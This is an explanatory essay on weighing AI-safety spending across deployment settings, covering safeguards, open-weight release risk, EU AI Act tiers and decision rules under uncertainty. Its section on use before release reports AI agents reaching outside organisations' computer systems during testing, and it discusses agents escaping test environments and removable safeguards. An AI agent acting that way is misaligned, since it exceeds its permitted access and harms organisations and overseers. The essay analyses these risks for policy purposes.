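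Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $10 million and prevent $50 million of harm to other people. A developer that never pays for the harm has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. If the law made it pay for more than a fifth of the harm, buying the safeguard would be cheaper than paying for the harm. A charity could pay the $10 million instead, but it might do more good by supporting work on liability rules, which would affect every developer.

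Responsibility in the study combines who ought to act, who has the skills and resources to act, and whose behaviour contributes to the harm. The experts gave one rating for all three. This makes the ratings hard to use in a particular setting, because different people control different factors in the breakdown. The developer has the most influence over the error rate, while a hospital decides how often to use the model and who checks its answers.

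Saeri and colleagues argue that for some severe risks, such as misaligned AI, action by users and the businesses that deploy a model would come too late or be too small. That is plausible for agents inside AI companies, where there may be no outside business to act. The argument is less convincing for everyday errors, since in the example the best use of the next $10 million is checking by pharmacists. The study also recognises that when responsibility is shared, each party may leave the work to the others.

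### Safeguards that work in every setting

Some safeguards, such as a pharmacist's check, apply in only one setting. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its outputs applies wherever the model is used. A safeguard in the model can therefore look weak in any one setting and still prevent more harm in total than a safeguard specific to one setting.

Suppose a $10 million improvement to the model would remove 1% of the harm in all four settings. Total expected harm is 15,500 deaths, so the improvement averts 155. The best grant for a single setting, clinical advice, averts 100. If s is the share of harm that the improvement removes everywhere, the two are equal when

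s × 15,500 = 100

The break-even value is about 0.65%. If the improvement removes more than that, it beats every grant for a single setting.

However, 100 of the 155 deaths averted by the improvement are among the potential victims of agents inside AI companies. Another 30 are in critical infrastructure, 20 among users of consumer assistants and 5 in clinical advice. Developers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. If this meant that the improvement had no effect inside AI companies, it would avert only 55 deaths, and clinical advice would again be the best choice. The break-even value would rise to about 1.8%.

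The total also assumes that every setting uses a model with the improvement. If only one developer adopts it, and that developer's models account for 40% of the harm in each setting, the improvement averts 62 deaths. Those models would have to account for about 65% of the harm for the improvement to avert as many deaths as the clinical grant.

Spending on both kinds of safeguard can make sense, but each reduces the value of the other. If a better model removed half of all clinical errors, pharmacists who caught a fifth of the remaining dangerous ones would prevent 50 deaths instead of 100.

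Safeguards on a model's answers can't prevent some harms. A perfectly reliable model could still put people out of work or make its owner extremely powerful. For these harms, MIT suggests measures such as competition policy and labour protections alongside technical ones.

### When attackers move elsewhere

The calculation above assumes that preventing harm in one setting does not move it to another. This holds for accidents, because a drug error that a pharmacist prevents does not reappear in another hospital. It can fail for attacks, because an attacker who meets a strong defence can look for a weaker one.

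Suppose a safeguard at large banks prevents $50 million of fraud, but the criminals redirect 60% of those attacks to smaller banks. If they steal as much per attack there, they take $30 million, and the safeguard has prevented only $20 million of fraud overall. If the smaller banks have weaker defences and lose twice as much per attack, they lose $60 million. The country's total losses then rise by $10 million, even though the large banks lose $50 million less.

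This favours safeguards that cover many targets, including those built into a model, because they leave attackers fewer unprotected targets to switch to. But attackers can also switch to another model, such as an open-weight model, whose developers let anyone download the learned numbers that make it work. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Users can also remove these models' safeguards fairly easily.

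A safeguard against deliberate misuse of a closed model may therefore delay attackers by only a few months, until they can do the same thing with an open one. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use the time well, for example by repairing flaws in important software or getting more DNA manufacturers to screen their orders. A funder should count the harm averted during the delay rather than assume the protection lasts all five years.

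### When many systems fail together

A widely used model can also fail in the same way everywhere at once. For example, twenty hospitals might each lose their AI system for one day a year. If they use different systems, the failures mostly fall on different days, and neighbouring hospitals can take the most urgent patients. One death per failure would mean 20 deaths a year. If all twenty use the same system, they lose it on the same day, no hospital has spare capacity, and 60 people might die.

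The number of failures is the same in both cases, but expected harm is higher in the second because failures do more damage when they happen at the same time. An analyst who studied one hospital and multiplied its expected deaths by twenty would miss two-thirds of the deaths.

Shared faults can also weaken the checks. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors let 1% through if they miss errors independently, but 10% if they always miss the same ones. Using two copies of the same model as checks could be little better than using one.

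AI companies already face this problem. Bengio and colleagues write that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight. AI oversight can still be better than none, because AI can read far more than any human team. But a company will be too optimistic if it estimates its chance of missing a failure by multiplying the miss rates of several similar models.

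### The cost of restricting use

Using AI less in a setting is the simplest way to cut the expected harm there, but it also reduces the benefits. Suppose the clinical model saves 3,000 lives over five years by finding diseases early. Banning it would prevent the 500 deaths it causes but allow 3,000 others, so 2,500 more people would die.

Restricting only the riskiest uses can save more lives on net than either a full ban or no restriction. If the riskiest tenth of uses causes half the deaths but provides only 5% of the lives saved, stopping those uses prevents 250 deaths but means 150 fewer lives are saved. The net gain is 100 lives, as much as the best $10 million grant for a single setting, and the restriction might cost far less to put in place.

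A good safeguard can also increase use. Bengio and colleagues describe doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents. If better checking cuts the clinical model's deaths per use by 20% and doctors respond by using the model 50% more, the deaths it causes rise from 500 to 600, and the lives it saves rise from 3,000 to 4,500. The net number of lives saved rises from 2,500 to 3,900, but the safeguard would count as a failure in a ranking based only on harm from AI.

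### Openly released models and marginal risk

The marginal risk of an open release is the harm it adds to what would happen without it. Suppose attackers would kill 100 people a year without AI, 130 with existing open models and 140 after a new release. The marginal risk of the new release is then 10 deaths a year.

| What would happen without the release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|
| Attackers would have no help from AI | 40 deaths a year |
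| Attackers would use existing open models | 10 deaths a year |
| A rival would release an equally capable model after six months | 5 deaths in total |

All three answers are correct subtractions, but none is the marginal risk for every purpose. A company deciding alone should ask what attackers would do if it kept its model closed, so the second or third row may be right. A government considering a rule for all developers can also prevent the rival's release, so it should not treat that release as inevitable. The first row measures the total risk that open AI models have added, which helps a government decide how much to spend on defences.

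The company's answer also depends on its prediction being correct. If the rival changes its mind, the release causes 10 deaths in every year that attackers find the model useful. A company that offers its model through a website can withdraw it if it discovers a problem, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The comparison should therefore cover the whole period when the model could do harm, not just the first year.

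Developers also need to test the version of a model that attackers will have, which may no longer have its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues recommend testing open models for the worst misuse before release, including versions deliberately retrained to do harm. They say careful filtering of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove. They also recognise that open models help with research and customisation, and developers need to weigh these benefits against the risks.

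### The European Union's tiers

The EU's AI Act ranks many deployment settings by risk. The European Commission describes the Act's rules as risk-based and aimed at specific uses of AI. According to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and applies stricter rules where the risk is higher.

There are four tiers, but the table splits the high-risk tier in two because its duties start on different dates. The dates come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

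| Tier | Example uses | Main rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| High risk: listed uses | Recruitment, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| High risk: regulated products | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, computer games | Few or no duties |

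National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* summarises the Act's principle as heavier obligations for systems with greater potential to harm health, safety or fundamental rights. This is an incomplete objective, because it covers both physical injury and unfair treatment by a recruitment tool but gives no way to weigh one against the other. The Act places recruitment and critical infrastructure in the same tier, which doesn't imply that they are equally dangerous. It also classifies systems by type of use, so one with a thousand users and one with a hundred million can face similar duties.

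The AI Act's use-based tiers alone would rank the settings in the invented example very differently from expected harm. Critical infrastructure and clinical advice could both fall into the high-risk tier, while consumer assistants would mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Agents inside AI companies, the setting with the largest expected harm, match none of the high-risk uses in the table. However, the Act regulates general-purpose models separately, by their capabilities, as European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

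A system's tier can depend on what its developer says it is for. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, ties a "safety function" to the provider's intended purpose. Software meant only to improve efficiency has no safety function, even if a fault in it could black out a city. This approach lets a company find out its duties before anything goes wrong, but harm depends on what a system does when it fails, whatever its maker intended.

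Other parts of the Act come closer to the four-factor breakdown. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance considers a system's actual influence on employment decisions, so a recruitment tool may be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final choice. This is sensible, because a manager who approves every recommendation catches no errors. Similarly, two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI-generated non-consensual intimate images and on child sexual abuse material, depend on more than whether a system can produce such material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to produce it, or if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate.

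The EU postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the dates should not be read as an order of urgency. The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

They do affect where a funder should spend. Suppose all the patients in the example live in the EU, the five years begin in January 2027, and the law forces hospitals' suppliers to make the same improvement as the grant from August 2028. The grant then makes a difference for only 19 of the 60 months and averts about 32 deaths instead of 100, which is fewer than a grant for consumer assistants would avert. It could avert more if hospitals keep using older systems. According to Legal 500, systems already on the market before the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, with special rules for systems that public authorities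 use.

### Use before release

A model can be dangerous before its release, although governments and companies often treat release as the moment when the danger begins. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had reached other organisations' computer systems during testing or training. The affected organisations had not chosen to use those agents, and withholding the models from the public would not have protected them.

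Use before release needs its own place in a comparison, because an estimate based on the number of customers would put its risk at zero. It involves far fewer uses than a consumer product, but other risk factors can be worse. The model may be the company's most capable and the one it understands least. Testers may also remove its safeguards and push it to attempt dangerous tasks to find out whether it can do them.

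The incidents are strong evidence that agents can get out of a test environment. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people, because an agent would also have to do enormous damage before anybody stopped it. Suppose a funder reached the 0.1% in the example by assuming a 10% chance that agents would reach outside systems and a 1% chance that this would then lead to the disaster. Now that agents have got out, the funder might raise the first figure to 100%, which makes the total 1% if the second stays the same. But most such escapes may be much less dangerous than the one the funder had in mind, in which case the second figure should fall. A funder who already expected escapes has little reason to change the estimate.

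Stopping these tests would also create risk, because a dangerous ability that nobody finds before release may reach millions of users. Isolating the test computers better and monitoring agents so they can be stopped quickly could make the tests safer while keeping most of their benefit.

Regulators have begun to look at this setting more closely. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. On 16 November, the Commission's AI Office also briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on incidents and on the automation of AI research, which is one of the main reasons companies run so many agents internally.

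## Choosing when estimates or objectives are disputed

Earlier sections used a 0.1% chance of a disaster involving agents inside AI companies. Suppose instead that experts disagree, putting the chance at 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The next $10 million still removes 0.5% of that chance, whichever estimate is right, and the same money spent on clinical advice still averts 100 deaths.

| Chance of the agent disaster | Expected deaths | Averted by $10 million for company agents | Averted by $10 million for clinical advice |
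|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 500 | 100 |

The right grant depends on which row is true, which nobody knows. Of four common rules for deciding under this uncertainty, two lead to one grant and two to the other.

| Rule | Company agents | Clinical advice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the central estimate | 50 averted | 100 averted | Clinical advice |
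| Make the worst result as good as possible | 5 averted | 100 averted | Clinical advice |
| Average the three estimates | 185 averted | 100 averted | Company agents |
| Keep the largest regret small | Regret of 95 | Regret of 400 | Company agents |

### Central estimates and averages

Using the central estimate takes the least work, and it is reasonable when errors in either direction would matter about equally. Here an underestimate would matter more. The grant for company agents averts 450 more deaths than expected if the true chance is ten times higher than the central estimate, but 45 fewer if it is ten times lower.

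Averaging accounts for this, but it requires a probability for each estimate. If all three are equally likely to be right, the grant for company agents averts (5 + 50 + 500) ÷ 3, or 185 deaths on average. About 90% of that comes from the highest estimate, so one pessimistic expert's estimate could determine where the money goes.

Treating the estimates as equally likely is a guess, but a funder who refuses to guess still has to choose, and each option does better under some probabilities than others. If the two lower estimates are equally likely, clinical advice averts more deaths on average only when the highest estimate has less than about a 15% chance of being right. Someone who prefers clinical advice can be asked whether they think the chance is that low.

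The choice also depends on the kind of average used. The ordinary average of the three probabilities is 0.37%. The geometric average, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root, is 0.1%, and a funder who used it would choose clinical advice. The ordinary average is correct if exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be that expert. The geometric average may be suitable if each expert has made a noisy guess at the same number, because one very high answer affects it less.

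### Break-even values

A funder can put off the argument about probabilities by working out which ones would change the decision. If p is the chance of the disaster, the two grants are equal when

10,000,000 × p × 0.5% = 100

The break-even value of p is 0.2%. Two experts who estimate p at 0.01% and 0.1% don't need to settle their disagreement to make this decision, because both estimates are below the break-even value.

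This is a simple form of sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to a calculation to see whether the result changes. Changing one input at a time can be misleading. If the chance of disaster is 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the grant for company agents averts 75 deaths. If the money removes 0.7% of the chance instead of 0.5%, it averts 70. Neither change alone puts the grant ahead of clinical advice, but both together do, by raising the total to 105.

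A break-even value reduces what experts need to agree on. If the break-even probability is 0.2%, they only have to agree on whether the true probability is above or below 0.2%, not on its exact value. The decision remains open if their estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, as they do when they range from 0.01% to 1%.

### The worst case and the largest regret

A funder who doesn't trust any probabilities can compare worst cases. The grant for company agents might avert only 5 deaths, while the clinical grant averts 100 whatever happens, so a cautious funder might choose the clinical grant.

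It's easy to apply this rule to the wrong quantity. The worst case for the grant is the one in which the disaster is least likely, which is the best case for everybody else. A funder who wanted to limit total expected deaths would look at the bottom row of the first table, where the four settings together cause 105,500. The clinical grant would reduce that to 105,400 and the grant for company agents to 105,000, so the same caution now favours company agents.

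Minimax regret avoids this ambiguity. Regret is the difference between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved in the same circumstances, so deaths that neither grant could prevent cancel out.

| Chance of the agent disaster | Regret after funding company agents | Regret after funding clinical advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 400 |
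| Largest regret | 95 | 400 |

Funding company agents has the smaller maximum regret. If the money can be divided and every dollar in a grant does the same good, giving $8.1 million to company agents and $1.9 million to clinical advice lowers the maximum regret further, to about 77 deaths.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but someone still has to decide which estimates are credible enough to include. Here, the funder chooses company agents only because the 1% estimate is included. If the highest credible estimate were below 0.39%, the funder would switch to clinical advice.

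Adding an option that the funder doesn't choose can also change the decision. Suppose a third project would use company agents to find faults in hospital equipment. It would avert 550 deaths if the agents are very safe (the 0.01% case) and none otherwise. The largest regrets become 545 for company agents, 450 for clinical advice and 500 for the new project. Clinical advice now has the smallest of these, so the funder switches to it from company agents.

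Defenders of the rule can reply that a new option changes what the funder could later regret missing. This reply makes sense for an official who will have to answer for the decision. It's less convincing for someone who only wants to prevent deaths, since the new option doesn't change how many deaths either original grant would prevent.

Policy writers use "low-regret" more loosely. Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* in response to an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to "pace" frontier AI development. They weren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they looked for preparations that would be worth making anyway. One of their five criteria is that a policy must have low costs, or clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. Another is that it should slow the spread of existing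 AI as little as possible. Their recommendations include better government expertise, technology for verifying agreements between countries that don't trust each other, and work to help society recover from disruption.

These criteria limit the regret from doing too much, but not from doing too little. Clinical advice has the larger maximum regret, yet it would look like a low-regret grant because it is the best choice at two of the three estimates and saves 100 people at all of them. Fist and colleagues partly answer this problem by arguing that preparation keeps stronger action available. They argue that their preferred form of pacing will be impossible later unless governments prepare for it now.

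### Finding out before choosing

Sometimes the best use of money is to find out which estimate is right. Suppose the three estimates are equally likely, and a study could identify the right one before the funder chooses. The funder would then pick clinical advice in two cases and company agents in the third, averting (100 + 100 + 500) ÷ 3, or about 233 deaths on average. The best choice without the study averts 185, so the study would avert about 48 more deaths on average.

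If the funder had to pay for the study out of the $10 million, and a smaller grant averted proportionately fewer deaths, the study would be worth up to about $2.1 million.

Information is valuable only if it could change the decision. A study that showed only whether the 1% estimate was right would be worth the full 48 deaths, because the funder would choose clinical advice under either of the other two estimates. Once the funder had ruled out 1%, a study to distinguish 0.01% from 0.1% would be worth nothing for this choice.

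Real studies of rare disasters are never this conclusive. Suppose a study tests only whether the 1% estimate is right, and its answer is correct 80% of the time. If the answer is yes, company agents avert an average of 343 deaths and the funder should choose them. If the answer is no, they avert an average of 80 and clinical advice is better. Following the study averts 197 deaths on average, so the study is worth 12 deaths averted, a quarter of the value of a perfect one.

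Waiting for a study also reduces a grant's benefit. If even a perfect study took a year, and the delay reduced either grant's benefit by a fifth, the funder would avert 187 deaths instead of 233, losing nearly all of the gain from the study. Calls for more research before acting often leave out this loss. But a published study can guide many funders, so a government or a large foundation may have good reason to pay for one that would be too expensive for a single grant.

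### Break-even tests for national spending

Governments face the same uncertainty with much larger sums. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger addressed it without starting from a forecast in an October 2025 RAND report, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. According to RAND's topic page on the September 11, 2001 terrorist attacks, which lists the report, they explored what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs.

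To estimate the losses, they drew analogies with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. In a later RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) writes that the resulting scenarios cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. Each falls well short of a national catastrophe, but he points out that enough of them could add up to a very large loss.

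A second RAND study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, applies a break-even test to research spending. The test is whether a major national investment could be justified across various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), a Society Speaks discussion page about the study.

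An invented programme costing $3.3 billion a year shows how such a test works. That is roughly what the US federal government spent on all non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. The programme would pay for itself if it did any one of the following each year:

| Effect of the programme | Amount needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Prevent incidents that cost $10 million each | 330 incidents |
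| Prevent incidents that cost $1 billion each | 3.3 incidents |
| Lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster | 3.3 percentage points |
| Raise a $1 trillion annual benefit from AI | 0.33% |

People who disagree about disasters might still agree on the programme because of the first row or the last. But a list like this can make almost any programme look good, since it has to succeed on only one row and the last row is easy to satisfy. There should therefore also be evidence that the programme would cause the improvement. Companies already have reasons to make products that customers trust, and CSIS puts US private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, so only improvements that companies would not have made anyway should count.

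Prevention and response also have different break-even points. Suppose each costs $100 million a year. A prevention programme that stops 5% of losses breaks even when AI incidents would otherwise cost $2 billion a year. A response programme that cuts losses by 20%, by limiting the damage once an incident has begun, breaks even at $500 million a year.

Jackson gives a further reason to invest in response and recovery. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. If so, preparing to recover is useful whether or not the worst predictions about AI come true. Jackson argues that a country that loses the race to build advanced AI could end up ahead over time if it handles incidents better than the winner.

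This is a good argument for some spending on recovery, but it doesn't show how much. Perrow's theory implies that accidents will happen, but it doesn't imply that they will do great damage. Spending on recovery is also useless against extinction. RAND funded the paper partly with gifts from donors, including Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds AI safety work. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

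### How much is it worth paying to avoid extinction?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses cost-benefit analysis, starting from US policymakers' value of around $10 million for preventing a death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. If the danger will arrive within two decades, spreading that amount over 20 years gives about 5% of GDP a year.

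Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* explains the reasoning with the example of car airbags. At a value of $10 million per life, a $500 airbag is worth buying if it lowers the owner's chance of dying by at least 1 in 20,000. Jones in effect applies the same reasoning to AI safety for the whole population.

Jones acknowledges that the 5% figure depends on how effective the spending is. His full model allows this to vary, and most of the scenarios he considered justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no value. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026). Some scenarios justify more than 20% of GDP. Jones told the school he couldn't give the exact amount to spend, but said it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

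Spending $310 billion a year for 20 years costs $6.2 trillion, ignoring growth and interest. At $10 million per life, the spending would have to save roughly 620,000 American lives to break even, or 0.18% of a population of 340 million. It is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by at least 0.18 percentage points. Spending 5% of GDP would have to lower that chance by 0.91 points, which would be nearly all of a 1% risk.

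Nobody knows whether $310 billion a year could do that. There may not be enough competent researchers or good projects to use so much money, and a reduction of 0.18 percentage points is impossible if the risk is only 0.1%. The case for spending a smaller amount is stronger, because the first projects are likely to be the most effective.

Using the result to set priorities is also a problem, because the test requires only that $10 million save at least one life, and the same money might save far more elsewhere. In the invented example, $10 million averts between 40 and 100 deaths depending on the setting, so all four grants pass easily and the test can't rank them. If a health programme in a poor country saved a life for every $5,000, the same $10 million would save 2,000 people.

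Even if all 8 billion people count, the AI spending saves far fewer lives per dollar than such a programme. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.18 percentage points saves about 15 million lives on average, at roughly $425,000 each. To match the programme's $5,000 per life, the $6.2 trillion would have to lower that chance by 15.5 percentage points.

Jones's supporters can reasonably reply that he was asking whether a country should spend more on AI safety and less on everything else it buys, most of which isn't life-saving health care abroad. A health programme also couldn't spend $6.2 trillion at $5,000 per life, because it would run out of people to save at that price. Both kinds of spending could therefore deserve more money. But a foundation with $10 million faces a different choice, and it should compare AI safety with the best alternative rather than with the $10 million standard.

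Platypus Economics discloses that Jones is now on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, although he wrote the papers behind the framework before he moved. The arithmetic is simple enough for anyone to check, so scrutiny should focus mainly on the assumption about how much risk the money would remove.

### Options that are better on every objective

Better estimates can't settle a dispute about what to achieve. Consider a foundation board with three members. One wants to avert as many deaths as possible, one wants to prevent disasters that kill at least 10,000 people, and the third cares only about disasters that kill at least 1 million. With the chance of the agent disaster back at 0.1%, the next $10 million does the following:

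| Deployment setting | Deaths averted | Cut in chance of 10,000 deaths or more (percentage points) | Cut in chance of 1 million deaths or more (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical advice | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Critical infrastructure | 60 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Agents inside AI companies | 50 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Consumer assistants | 40 | 0 | 0 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Each of the first three settings dominates consumer assistants, so the board can reject the grant for consumer assistants without settling its dispute. Rejecting dominated options is the least controversial method, because every member would agree to the decision.

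Testing for dominance rarely settles the choice, though. Each of the remaining settings is best on one of the three objectives, so none dominates another. Dominance can also disappear when somebody adds an objective. If a fourth member gave priority to poor people, and most users of consumer assistants were poor, the grant that everyone had rejected could be worth considering again. The test is still worth doing first, since it removes bad options with little effort and leaves the board with the choices it disagrees about.

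### Weighted scores

Organisations often deal with several objectives by scoring each option on each objective, multiplying the scores by weights and adding the results. Suppose the best setting on each objective gets 100 points and the others get points in proportion. The board's decision then depends on the weights for averting deaths, preventing disasters that kill 10,000 people and preventing disasters that kill 1 million.

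| Weights | Clinical advice | Critical infrastructure | Agents inside AI companies | Consumer assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 60 | 56 | 50 | 24 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50 | 55 | 50 | 20 |
| 50%, 10%, 40% | 50 | 40 | 65 | 20 |

A board might easily agree to any of three sets of weights, and each set produces a different winner. Anyone who wants a particular grant to win can probably find respectable weights that rank it first.

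The usual precaution is to agree on the weights before seeing the scores and then vary them to test the result. If the same option ranks first under every set of weights that a member would defend, the dispute doesn't affect the decision. If the top option changes, the board at least knows that its members disagree about values and can stop asking for better data.

Weights also have no meaning without a scale. Many scoring systems give 0 to the worst option on each objective and 100 to the best. Suppose the board does this with weights of 55%, 40% and 5%. Infrastructure ranks first with 58 points, against 55 for clinical advice. If the board then removes consumer assistants, an option it had already rejected, the number of deaths averted that scores 0 rises from 40 to 50. Infrastructure drops to 51 points, and clinical advice ranks first.

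The board can avoid this by weighing actual quantities. For example, if it counted each death in a disaster as more than 1.67 ordinary deaths, infrastructure would rank first, as in the section on catastrophes, whether or not consumer assistants were on the list.

### Weighing moral views by their probability

One person can be torn between objectives just as a board can. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. One proposal is to treat it like uncertainty about facts and maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness means how good an option is according to a particular moral view:

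expected choiceworthiness = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

Here c is the funder's confidence in each view, as a probability, and v is the value of the option according to that view.

Suppose a funder has 90% confidence in a view that counts only people alive today and 10% in one that also counts future people, with a trillion lives at stake. Under the extinction assumptions from an earlier section, the grant for company agents saves 54 lives on the first view and 550 on the second. Its expected choiceworthiness is 0.9 × 54 + 0.1 × 550, or about 104. The clinical grant scores 100 on both views, so the funder should choose the grant for company agents, even though the clinical grant scores higher on the view they think is 90% likely to be right.

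Critics call this fanatical because a view with enormous stakes can determine the choice even when the funder has little confidence in it. If the second view counted 100 trillion lives, less than 0.1% confidence in it would be enough to make the funder choose company agents. Someone could keep inventing views with higher stakes, and the funder would have to follow whichever had the highest.

The formula also works only if every view uses the same unit. Both views in the example count lives, so they can be compared. But the view that companies must never impose a serious risk on people without their consent may not involve quantities at all, and nobody knows how many lives equal one violation.

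In their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend the approach for views that can be compared. For numerical views with no common unit, they suggest rescaling the views so that they all have the same spread of values. This also prevents fanaticism. With only two grants to choose between, each view's influence would be proportional to the funder's confidence in it, and the funder would choose clinical advice by 90% to 10%. But rescaling ignores differences in how much is at stake under each view, which may matter. Here, the choice affects hundreds of lives instead of dozens if the second view is right.

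### A parliament of moral views

Nick Bostrom proposed a different method in 2009, based on work with Ord. The funder imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the funder's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate over many decisions and then vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of being chosen will equal its share of the vote. This is meant to stop a view with 51% of the seats from winning everything.

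Suppose 60% of the delegates count only present people and 40% also count future people. They have to decide where to spend $10 million and whether to delay the release of a risky model. The first group values the clinical grant at 100 lives and the grant for company agents at 54, and thinks the delay would lead to 5 deaths. The second group values the clinical grant at 100 lives and the grant for company agents at 550, and thinks the delay would save 1,000 lives.

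If the two groups don't cooperate, the first expects a 60% chance of the clinical grant with no delay and a 40% chance of the grant for company agents with a delay. The first group values this gamble at about 80 lives, and the second values it at 680. If they instead agree on the clinical grant and the delay, the first group values the result at 95 lives and the second at 1,100. Both do better because each gives way on the issue it cares less about.

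This gives minority views some influence without letting the views that claim the highest stakes dominate, and it doesn't require a common unit. The main weakness is that no real parliament exists, so the funder has to guess what the delegates would agree to, and could easily guess the outcome they already wanted. The answer can also depend on which decisions the delegates bargain over together and what happens if they fail to agree.

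Supporters can make the procedure stricter by choosing a mathematical bargaining rule in advance, but people then have to agree on the rule. Without one, the parliament may be more useful for finding compromises than for ranking grants. The example suggests looking for a measure that one side values highly and the other barely minds, which would also help a real board.

### Splitting the budget between worldviews

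Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has used a more practical method, which Holden Karnofsky called worldview diversification. In 2016, he defined this as putting significant resources behind each worldview the organisation found highly plausible. A worldview here combines moral commitments with beliefs about which kinds of evidence to trust. He later distinguished worldviews that prioritise the long-term future, people alive today, and people and animals alive today. The organisation has divided its grants broadly between global health and wellbeing and global catastrophic risks.

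The invented example shows why splitting the budget can be attractive. Half of the earlier $40 million goes to a team that wants to avert as many deaths as possible, and half to a team that wants to lower the chance of a disaster that kills at least 1 million people. Returns halve after each $10 million.

| Who controls the money | Deaths averted | Share of the chance of a million-death disaster removed |
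|---|---|---|
| The first team controls everything | 260 | 0.5% |
| The teams have $20 million each | 235 | 0.75% |
| The second team controls everything | 94 | 0.94% |

With an equal split, the first team funds clinical advice and infrastructure, while the second spends its whole share on company agents. Each objective gets at least 80% of the best result possible with the entire budget. Neither team has to persuade the other, and nobody has to decide how to weigh ordinary deaths against disasters.

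Karnofsky's case for splitting the budget depends largely on diminishing returns. If every grant did as much good as the first, moving half of the budget from one team to the other would halve the benefit to the first team's objective. A foundation that was 90% confident in one worldview would then have little reason to move the money merely to be even-handed. Karnofsky also had other reasons, including that building expertise in several fields makes it possible for the organisation to change direction if its views change.

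The hardest criticism to answer is that the shares are arbitrary. A 50–50 split and an 80–20 split can both count as diversification, and choosing between them raises the same moral dispute the method was meant to avoid. Fixed shares can also waste money. If the catastrophe team has run out of good projects this year while the health team is turning excellent ones away, both could gain if the catastrophe team lent the health team money and was repaid with interest when its own opportunities improved.

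Regular reviews and trades between the teams can reduce that waste, but they can't show that any particular split is right. The best argument for splitting is that it makes large errors harder to make. In the example, giving everything to the second team would avert 166 fewer deaths than the first team could have averted, while an equal split would avert 25 fewer. This argument is much weaker for a donor with $10,000, who can support one cause and rely on others to fund the rest.
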